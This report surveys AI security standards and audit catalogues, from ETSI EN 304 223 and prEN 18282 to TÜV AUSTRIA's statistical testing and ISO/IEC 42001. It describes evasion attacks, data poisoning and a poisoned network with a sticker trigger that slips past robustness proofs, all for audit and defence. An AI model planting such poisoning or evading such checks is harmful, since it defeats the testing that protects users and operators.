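ETSI is the third recognised European standards body, alongside CEN and CENELEC. Its AI security standard began as the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The government submitted the code to ETSI, which published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and, on 8 December, adopted a European standard based on it. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish the European standard as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

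The ETSI standard does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the Act's standards, and the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link the ETSI standard to any EU law. The standard's influence will come mainly through contracts. The AI Standards Hub expects organisations to refer to it in procurement and use it when preparing evidence for audits.

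ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles, arranged in five phases from design to disposal. Each principle has numbered provisions, most of them addressed to developers, "system operators" who run the AI, or "data custodians" who control its data. One organisation can hold all three roles, such as a bank that builds and runs a loan model using its own records.

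None of the provisions contains a numerical limit. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but doesn't describe the attacker. Hardly any neural network could meet this requirement if it were read literally, because an attacker with enough access can fool almost all of them. Provision 5.1.3-1 partly addresses this by requiring developers and operators to analyse threats. But covering attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, is only recommended ("should"), so a company could leave them out and still claim to meet all of the provision's mandatory parts.

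### From one provision to the evidence

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to ensure that every model they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. A companion guide from ETSI (2025) suggests measures for four example systems. For one of them, a fraud detector, it recommends testing for the evasion attacks identified in the threat model and for ordinary weaknesses in the application and its interfaces.

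Suppose a bank uses machine-learning software to block suspicious card payments. An assessor would first ask for the threat model, the document that lists possible attacks with their likelihood, severity and countermeasures. It should cover a thief who makes small purchases with a stolen card to learn which payments the software blocks. The assessor would then look for a test of that threat and check how many attempts the testers made, what they knew about the model, and whether they tested the version in service. The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them. It also recommends that developers share the findings with operators. The guide's example is a finding that a detector stops fewer evasion attacks when the payment goes to a shop the customer has used before.

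If the testers got 30 of 100 fraudulent payments past the software, the bank would still meet provision 5.2.5-1, which requires a test but no particular result. Under another provision, operators are to choose controls based partly on their cost and the company's own tolerance for risk. The bank therefore sets its own limit, as in credit scoring, and the standard contains no figure an assessor could use to show that 30 is too many.

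The provisions on records are easier to audit. Developers often discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so the standard requires them to document where they obtained public training data and how they used it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the time of collection. An assessor can pick 50 training pictures at random and ask for these details. If a website later turns out to have hosted doctored pictures for a week in March, the developer can check whether it collected any pictures from that site that week. The records can shorten the time a poisoned model stays in use, though they do not prevent poisoning.

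Two assessors could still demand different amounts of evidence for the same provision. ETSI has a separate specification, TS 104 216, for assessing conformity with the standard. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a summary by the British trade association techUK, described the specification as still in development.

### The drafts prEN 18282 and ISO/IEC 27090

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the May 2026 draft of prEN 18282. The German comment period ended on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Under the draft, a provider identifies the system's assets, vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, and selects measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. Its testing chapter has clauses on what the attacker is assumed to know and on acceptance criteria, neither of which EN 304 223 specifies.

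The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. It also lets providers replace techniques that are "not reasonably attainable" with others, if they justify the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but an auditor may then have to judge a written justification instead of a test result.

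The draft's definition of risk, adapted from EU law, combines the size of a loss with the probability of an incident. A provider that has never noticed an attack could therefore rate the probability as low and test very little. Rating the effort an attack requires, as ISO/SAE 21434 does for cars, avoids this problem because the rating does not depend on whether anyone has tried the attack.

Weaknesses in the draft could survive into the published standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. Auditors using the first edition might therefore have to work with an acceptance criterion that a commenter had already pointed out was too vague.

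ISO/IEC 27090 is an international guide to security threats against AI systems. prEN 18282 adapts its definition of data poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090, which it cites as a draft international standard. An auditor can use the guide to look for attacks missing from a threat model, but can't certify a product against it because it offers guidance rather than requirements.

### Threat analysis in medicine and aviation

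Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new device submissions since March 2023. It covers devices whose software can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack, such as retinal software that sends pictures to a server. The maker must have a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale, provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, supply patches and list the software components.

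Under FDA guidance, device makers rate each threat by how easily someone could exploit it, because past incidents do not give a reliable probability. They then test whether each countermeasure stops the threat it was designed for, feed the device malformed inputs, scan for known vulnerabilities and have testers try to break in. The report on the break-in attempts should describe the testers' independence, their methods and the time they spent, so a reviewer can see how much effort the device withstood.

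Section 524B does not mention AI, but the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices covers threats such as data poisoning, evasion and model theft. A maker of retinal software could respond by having testers alter images on their way to the server and count how many diseased eyes the network then labels healthy. The maker would still have to propose a limit on those errors.

In aviation, the EU rules known as Part-IS have applied to aircraft designers and manufacturers since October 2025, and to airlines and maintenance companies since February 2026. Each organisation must run a security management system, identify attacks that could endanger flight safety, and classify them by their potential to occur and the severity of the consequences. Separate standards, ED-202A and ED-203A, set out tests of the aircraft. The tests include "refutation", in which testers try to show that a protective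 measure does not work.

Part-IS contains no requirements specific to AI either. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to identify the security risks that machine learning introduces, document their countermeasures and verify that these work. For the landing aid, an auditor applying Part-IS would ask who can change the training images. The product's own security assessment covers whether false runway markings in a field could mislead the network.

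### A robustness limit for the baler's camera

A robustness limit can put a number on resistance to evasion. Suppose the baler's manufacturer allows an attacker to change the brightness of every pixel by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 255. A test picture x counts as robust if the network detects the person in every altered picture x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The manufacturer sets ε at 8 and requires at least 85 per cent of the test pictures to be robust. With 1,000 pictures of people on the belt, the results might be:

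| Check | Pictures |
|---|---|
| network correct without any change | 990 |
| still correct after a quick attack | 930 |
| still correct after a stronger attack as well | 890 |
| proved robust by formal verification | 830 |

After the stronger attack, 89 per cent of the pictures survived. Further attacks could lower that share but not raise it, so at most 89 per cent of the pictures are robust. Formal verification proved that no permitted change can hide the person in 830 of the pictures, so at least 83 per cent are robust. For another 60, the attacks found no harmful change, but the verifier could not rule one out. The evidence therefore does not settle whether the network meets the 85 per cent threshold, although a manufacturer that relied on the attacks alone would have passed it.

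Surviving a few attacks is weak evidence that a defence is secure. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences that had withstood their inventors' tests. Seven worked largely by hiding the information that standard attacks use to find harmful changes to an input. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. An auditor should therefore ask whether the testers designed an attack for the network being audited or only ran a standard program.

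The manufacturer or auditor chooses ε, and that choice matters as much as the choice of attack. A manufacturer could pass more easily by choosing a smaller ε, and at zero the network would score 99 per cent. Researchers often use 8 out of 255 for small colour pictures because people hardly notice the change. That makes sense if the attacker must also deceive a human observer, but nobody checks the baler's pictures. A patterned jacket might change only 5 per cent of the pixels, but by far more than 8 levels, which puts it outside the bound. Even a network with a perfect score could therefore miss the jacket. To cover this attack, the manufacturer would need a second limit that allows any pattern within the area of the clothing.

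The bound also needs a stated unit. The traffic-sign audit used a bound of 0.3 without giving the scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.3 on each pixel allows a change of about 76 brightness levels out of 255. The same bound on the Euclidean distance across a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture allows a typical change of between one and two levels. A network could pass one of these tests easily and fail the other.

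As with the landing aid, a proof holds only for the chosen pictures and bound. As networks grow, formal verification becomes slower or leaves more pictures undecided. It can also miss poisoning. A poisoned network might be provably robust to small changes in brightness and still fail to detect anyone wearing a yellow sticker, because the sticker is a larger change than the bound allows.

### Scoring the gaps in AI frameworks

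A system can comply with a framework and still be insecure. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tries to measure the difference between compliance and security in three documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each document line by line and noted any recommendation that could weaken security if a company followed it as written. Four industry experts then checked the findings.

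The researchers identified 136 concerns, rated the probability and severity of each, and combined the ratings into scores. By their measures, the NIST framework leaves 69 per cent of the identified risks unaddressed, and the ICO toolkit leaves 80 per cent of its high-risk concerns unresolved. ALTAI scored worst for exposure to attacks. The main causes included poorly defined processes and too little guidance on implementation.

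The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, with reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they read the text consistently, but not that the concerns lead to successful attacks. The probabilities are judgements about a document's wording and were not measured on systems whose makers followed it. The percentages also depend on how finely the researchers divided the problems, since splitting one unresolved concern into three would worsen a framework's score.

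The choice of documents is a further weakness. The paper acknowledges that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI had other purposes, such as protecting people's rights, but argues that the comparison is justified because many organisations use them as security guides anyway. Its results are a reasonable warning to those organisations, but not evidence about dedicated security standards such as EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted after the study ended. The same method would probably flag the ETSI provision on withstanding attacks, because the provision doesn't define the attacker.

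Even with better wording, auditors would lack an agreed way to check compliance. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. The participants ranked developing protocols to audit and verify the security of AI companies and systems seventh in importance. Specifications for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, came second in cost-effectiveness.

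Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security audits, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Independent reviewers assessed the paper for RAND with this conflict in mind. The agenda concentrates on the most advanced AI systems and on attackers backed by governments, so its ranking may not suit a bank or a baler manufacturer. But its call for auditing protocols matches a gap in EN 304 223, which ETSI published before the method for assessing conformity was ready.

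## Audit catalogues and testing standards for any sector

Inspection companies, research institutes and public agencies have written audit catalogues for AI in general to fill gaps like the one in ETSI's standard. These catalogues list criteria and the evidence an auditor should ask for. A catalogue meant to cover every sector cannot contain a sensible error limit, so somebody else has to set it. The catalogues differ in who sets the limit and in what the auditor asserts in the final report.

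### Three steps in TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue

TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection company, has been developing its Trusted AI catalogue with the Johannes Kepler University in Linz since 2019. The first edition, which Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) presented in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, was limited to supervised learning and low-criticality uses. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the second edition, which covers secure software development, ethics, data privacy and, above all, functional requirements. These requirements span 13 stages, from the first idea for a system to its user manual.

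The method has three core steps, which the paper illustrates with a network that looks for scratches on painted metal parts. Four-fifths of the parts are blue and the rest are red.

First, the developer defines the application domain statistically. The definition describes where the system will work and how its data arise, sets technical conditions such as part size and image resolution, and specifies how to draw independent samples. The test result depends on the sampling method. Suppose 80 per cent of the parts in production are blue and the rest are red, and a detector classifies every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. It scores 80 per cent if testers pick parts at random from production, but 50 per cent if they pick equal numbers of each colour.

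Second, the developer sets minimum performance requirements based on the business case, the law and a risk analysis. For critical requirements, it can demand stronger statistical evidence, depending on how much residual risk it is willing to accept. This works well for detecting scratches, because the manufacturer bears most of the consequences of mistakes, but less well for recruitment software, where applicants bear much of the risk without having a say in how much is acceptable.

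Third, the auditor requires a statistical test on data that has never been fed to the network or shown to its developers. Suppose that accuracy must exceed 90 per cent. A detector that classifies 94 of 100 parts correctly fails, because one with a true accuracy of only 90 per cent would do at least as well about 12 per cent of the time, above the usual limit of 5 per cent. A detector that classifies 188 of 200 correctly passes, because the corresponding chance is about 3 per cent, but it would have failed with one more error. A detector whose true accuracy is 94 per cent has only about a 58 per cent chance of passing with 200 parts, and about an 87 per cent chance with 400.

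The calculation is exact, but two people may read the written domain definition differently. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a legal idea to deal with this, taking the true domain to be what an "average informed user" would understand it to be. That gives a court a standard to apply, but an auditor still has to decide whether, for example, a lightly dusty part belongs in the sample.

### Faults the auditors met

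Leaked test data is a typical fault in TÜV AUSTRIA's audits. Some developers had scaled their data or chosen the most informative features before splitting off the test set, so the test data influenced the training. Others had put pictures from the same video into both the training and test sets. Schweighofer and colleagues also cite a well-known pneumonia detector built on 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. Its developers first split the X-rays at random, which put X-rays of the same patients in both sets. When they later kept each patient's X-rays together, the measured performance fell.

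Data collection can also cause a leak. If all recordings of one bird species are compressed files and those of another are not, a network can learn to distinguish the file formats instead of the species. A test set from the same sources won't reveal the flaw because it has the same one. In tabular data, an auditor can look for such leaks by training a model on each feature alone, since a near-perfect result from a single feature is suspicious.

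Vague domain definitions caused other faults. One example is a system meant for use across Europe but trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Some definitions left out the recording equipment. Some developers simulated operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing them, much as the auditors of the traffic-sign network simulated rain. The list also includes test sets that were too small and accuracy figures without precision or recall.

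TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors also consider it a mistake to trust a network because a heat map highlights the centre of the object. The traffic-sign audit accepted this evidence for Requirement 33. Schweighofer and colleagues use such maps only to find faults, such as reliance on a watermark, because no current method can establish that a network uses the right features.

The paper does not report how often each fault occurred, and the audited companies had chosen to be audited. The list is therefore a good guide to what an auditor should look for, but it cannot be used to estimate how common the faults are.

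### Retraining and changing conditions

As with retinal software, each time a model is retrained and retested, the chance grows that an inadequate version will pass. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two procedures that cap the total risk of certifying any inadequate version at a fixed level, such as 5 per cent.

In fixed sequence testing, the auditor tests each new version at the full 5 per cent level, but the first failure ends the series. The fallback procedure lets testing continue after a failure. The developer divides the 5 per cent among the planned versions in advance. With five versions and equal shares, the auditor tests the first at 1 per cent, which on 200 parts requires 190 correct answers instead of the 188 needed at 5 per cent. If the first version passes, its share is added to the second's, and the auditor tests the second at 2 per cent. If the first fails, the auditor tests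 the second at 1 per cent. Each test still needs fresh samples.

Performance can also fall while the network stays the same, because its surroundings change. Schweighofer and colleagues give a bound for this:

|err_p − err_q| ≤ d(p, q)

Here err_p is the error rate in the original domain p, err_q is the error rate in the changed domain q, and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under p and q. The bound assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same. If red parts rise from 20 to 40 per cent of production and nothing else changes, d is 0.2, so accuracy can fall by at most 20 percentage points. The detector that misclassifies every red part falls from 80 to 60 per cent accuracy, while one that is equally accurate on both colours loses nothing. A measured shift therefore does not prove that the detector has become worse,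 but it is a reason to check a new labelled sample.

### What the certificate asserts

The certificate states that the system meets the catalogue's requirements, including the performance test. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) called it the only commercial certificate then available that covered the quality of the final product as well as its development. The certificate is not part of an accredited scheme and does not replace the conformity assessment under the EU AI Act. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) adds that the catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot use it to repeat an assessment.

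In the APA-OTS press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), Michael Weberberger says companies need not wait for finished standards, and that trust comes from verifiable evidence rather than self-assessment. He manages TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA, a university and a software research centre. The release advertises the whole process, from a first review and gap analysis to certification by TÜV AUSTRIA. A buyer should ask whether the certifier's joint venture helped prepare the system for the audit.

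Germany's TÜV organisations will start regular operation of a joint AI certification programme in 2027, after pilots that included the Baden-Württemberg police, according to "TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb" in *manage it*. Companies can choose the programme's three modules separately, so a buyer needs to know which ones a certificate covers.

### AIC4, A5 and the Fraunhofer catalogue

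AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services, leaves the final judgement to the customer. It extends C5, an older cloud security catalogue, with criteria for robustness, performance, reliability, data, explainability and bias. According to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, using AIC4 is voluntary and no certification procedure exists. BSI does not choose the auditors or review their reports.

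Suppose that factories rent the scratch detector as a cloud service. An auditor could report that the provider analysed how poor lighting affects the network, took measures and documented what remained unsolved. According to BSI, such a report does not imply that the robustness or performance is appropriate for a customer's use. A factory that paints aircraft parts might reject a remaining weakness that a toy factory would accept. Customers have to make this judgement themselves, and they also bear the remaining risk. That is reasonable for a large manufacturer with its own engineers, but a small workshop may be unable to interpret the report.

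BSI has stopped updating AIC4 while international work continues. usd's *A5* (2026) reported in July that BSI had published a draft of a broader framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, and was taking comments until 31 August. The framework's first criteria form a baseline module for any technology and application, so the module is unlikely to contain error limits.

A5 follows the C5 method and the international standard ISAE 3000, which BDO's *ISAE 3000* describes as the overarching standard for assurance work outside financial reporting. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can give reasonable assurance, a positive opinion that the subject meets the criteria, or limited assurance, a statement based on less evidence that the auditor found nothing to suggest otherwise. A customer therefore has to check both which type of assurance the auditor gave and which criteria the auditor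 applied.

The Fraunhofer institute IAIS published its own catalogue in German, *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2021). The developer first rates how much protection the application needs in areas such as fairness, transparency and reliability. For each relevant risk, the developer then sets targets, chooses criteria for meeting them, and documents the measures taken. The assessor judges whether the developer's argument is sound and whether the remaining risks are acceptable.

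In *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to a publicly available AI system. The catalogue gave the evaluation a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use. It relies on the developers' reasoning, which makes it hard to apply once they have gone. The system no longer had an active development team, so nobody could fill gaps in its documentation.

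| Catalogue | Who sets the limit | What the final report asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI | the developer, from its risk analysis | the system meets the catalogue, and a test shows performance above the minimum |
| AIC4 | the provider for its service, and the customer for the intended use | the provider's processes and controls meet the criteria |
| A5 (draft) | probably the audited organisation | an ISAE 3000 conclusion about the criteria |
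| Fraunhofer | the developer, who must justify the targets | the measures support the targets, and the remaining risks are or are not acceptable |

The BSI catalogue for finance leaves the pass marks to the bank or its auditor in a similar way.

### Certifying the company and its certifier

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, such as risk assessments, internal audits and a way of correcting mistakes. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify such systems, including the competence of their auditors. In August 2026, DIN (2026) published a draft that would adopt ISO/IEC 42006 as a European standard.

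A buyer can't tell from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate which of two detectors is better. Suppose the maker of the scratch detector requires a test before each release, records that the latest version misses 12 per cent of scratches, and assigns an engineer to improve it. A certifier could find that the company follows its procedures and meets the standard. A competitor whose detector misses 2 per cent could hold the same certificate, or fail the audit because nobody had recorded who approved the release.

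Sampling weakens the connection further. If a company runs 40 models, the certifier may examine the records of only a few. Management-system certificates usually run for three years with yearly surveillance audits, and the company may retrain a model many times in that period. Both limits also apply to audits of the AI Act's own management standard, EN 18286.

The certificate is still useful because a product test covers one version, while a management audit can show how the company handles the next one. But Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* notes that ISO/IEC 42006 does not cover the assurance of individual AI systems and has not been aligned with ISAE 3000. ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to guide people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. It was still a draft in 2026, open for comments until 3 November, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

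### Choosing tests for one image classifier

Another group of international documents helps testers choose methods:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11:2020 | techniques for testing AI-based systems | technical report, guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 | applying general software-testing standards to AI | technical specification, planned as the successor to TR 29119-11 |
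| ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 | measuring classification performance | technical specification, with a broader successor in draft in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 | overview of robustness methods for neural networks | technical report |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 | formal methods for robustness | full international standard |

Other parts of the 42119 series, including one on red-teaming, were in development in 2025, so auditors should check the current stage of each part they cite in an audit plan.

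For the scratch detector, a tester would start with the first two documents. They help when the tester does not know the right answer, for instance because inspectors disagree about a faint mark. Metamorphic testing checks a relation between two answers, so the tester does not need to know the right one. Mirroring a photograph, for example, should not change the verdict. Back-to-back testing compares a new version with an old one on the same pictures. Combinatorial testing covers combinations of colour, part size and lighting.

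TS 4213 then helps with the metrics. Suppose 50 of 1,000 parts are scratched, and the detector finds 40 of them but wrongly rejects 19 good parts. Its accuracy is 97.1 per cent, but its recall, the share of scratched parts it finds, is only 80 per cent. Its precision, the share of rejected parts that are scratched, is 68 per cent. If 40 of the scratched parts are blue and ten are red, and the detector misses four blue parts and six red ones, its recall is 90 per cent for blue parts and 40 per cent for red.

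The specification also covers statistical tests for comparing classifiers, such as McNemar's test, which uses only the parts that two versions classify differently. If a new version corrects 15 of the old one's errors and makes five new ones, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally accurate. The tester can reasonably conclude that the new version is better, but the test does not show whether it is good enough.

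For robustness, TR 24029-1 distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods. A tester worried about ageing lamps could darken the pictures in steps and plot the recall at each one, or apply a formal method from part 2 to small changes in brightness, as for the baler's camera. The tester has to choose how large a change to cover. Even when applied correctly, all these documents together give an auditor no basis for rejecting a detector with a recall of 80 per cent.

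Tests of the classifier can also miss faults in the rest of the system. The detector might correctly identify a scratched part, but the gate behind it might run a fraction of a second late and remove the next part instead. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a finding that more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI address the model and only 3 per cent address the full system. They point to aviation, where auditors test the whole system for faults. For the detector, that means sending marked parts down the real line and counting what ends up in the reject bin.

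### Which properties auditors can assess

In 2022, the German TÜV association, the research institute Fraunhofer HHI and BSI proposed the Certification Readiness Matrix to track the progress of audit methods. The matrix has rows for the stages of a system's life and for its surroundings, and columns for seven properties. Each cell gets a score from 0 (no audit is possible) to 10 (a full audit is possible).

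Berghoff and colleagues applied the matrix to ten talks from an October 2021 workshop. One was about an app for detecting skin cancer, where TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue had helped to identify problems with private and biased data. Traceability, risk management and parts of performance were the most ready properties, because auditors could adapt methods from conventional software. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability were the least ready.

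Berghoff and colleagues assigned these scores by intuition and warned against overrating them. For each cell, they took the highest score from any talk, so the matrix shows the best case rather than what an ordinary auditor could do. They left out bias, privacy and human oversight. The broad pattern is still plausible, because BSI also describes the auditability of robustness and explainability as an open question in its answers about AIC4.

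The pattern also explains why the number of satisfied criteria is a poor summary of an audit that uses a long catalogue. An auditor can complete the sections on documentation and responsibilities with confidence, and a report with 90 satisfied criteria may look reassuring even if the few unsettled ones concern robustness.

### A standing board for audit criteria

David Manheim and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that publishing ever more audit standards can do harm, because the standards contradict one another, are ignored and soon fall behind the technology. They instead propose a permanent board to develop audit methods and keep them up to date. Financial auditing already has such bodies, including the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which wrote ISAE 3000.

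Some evidence supports the diagnosis. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits that cover more than the model and found more than 28 approaches. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. BSI's decision to freeze AIC4 also shows that a catalogue can stay in circulation after its publisher stops revising it.

One objection is that a new board would add another set of criteria for AI to those that ISO, CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and national agencies already write. None of these bodies has to defer to a new board, so it would need legal authority, or at least the backing of regulators, before its methods replaced theirs.

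Frequent updates also make planning harder for a manufacturer that spends two years collecting test data and needs to know that the criteria will still apply at the end. In the EU, only the version of a standard cited in the Official Journal gives a presumption of compliance, so a board could revise its text quickly without changing what the law accepts. Transition periods would help manufacturers but slow the updates the board exists to make.

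People would also dispute who controls the board. Those who understand AI audits best often work for AI companies or for firms that sell audits, and the complaint about the EU's standards committee shows how contentious their influence can be. The board could reduce this problem with little effort by publishing its members' employers and the reasons for each decision.

A board would be more useful for questions that arise in every sector, such as who draws the test data, which confidence level applies and what a report must disclose. A buyer could then see from any audit report whether "94 per cent accurate" meant 94 parts out of 100, which fails TÜV AUSTRIA's test, or 188 out of 200, which passes. A board would know less than a rail or medical regulator about how many errors are tolerable, and it could not supply a robustness test that researchers have not yet found.
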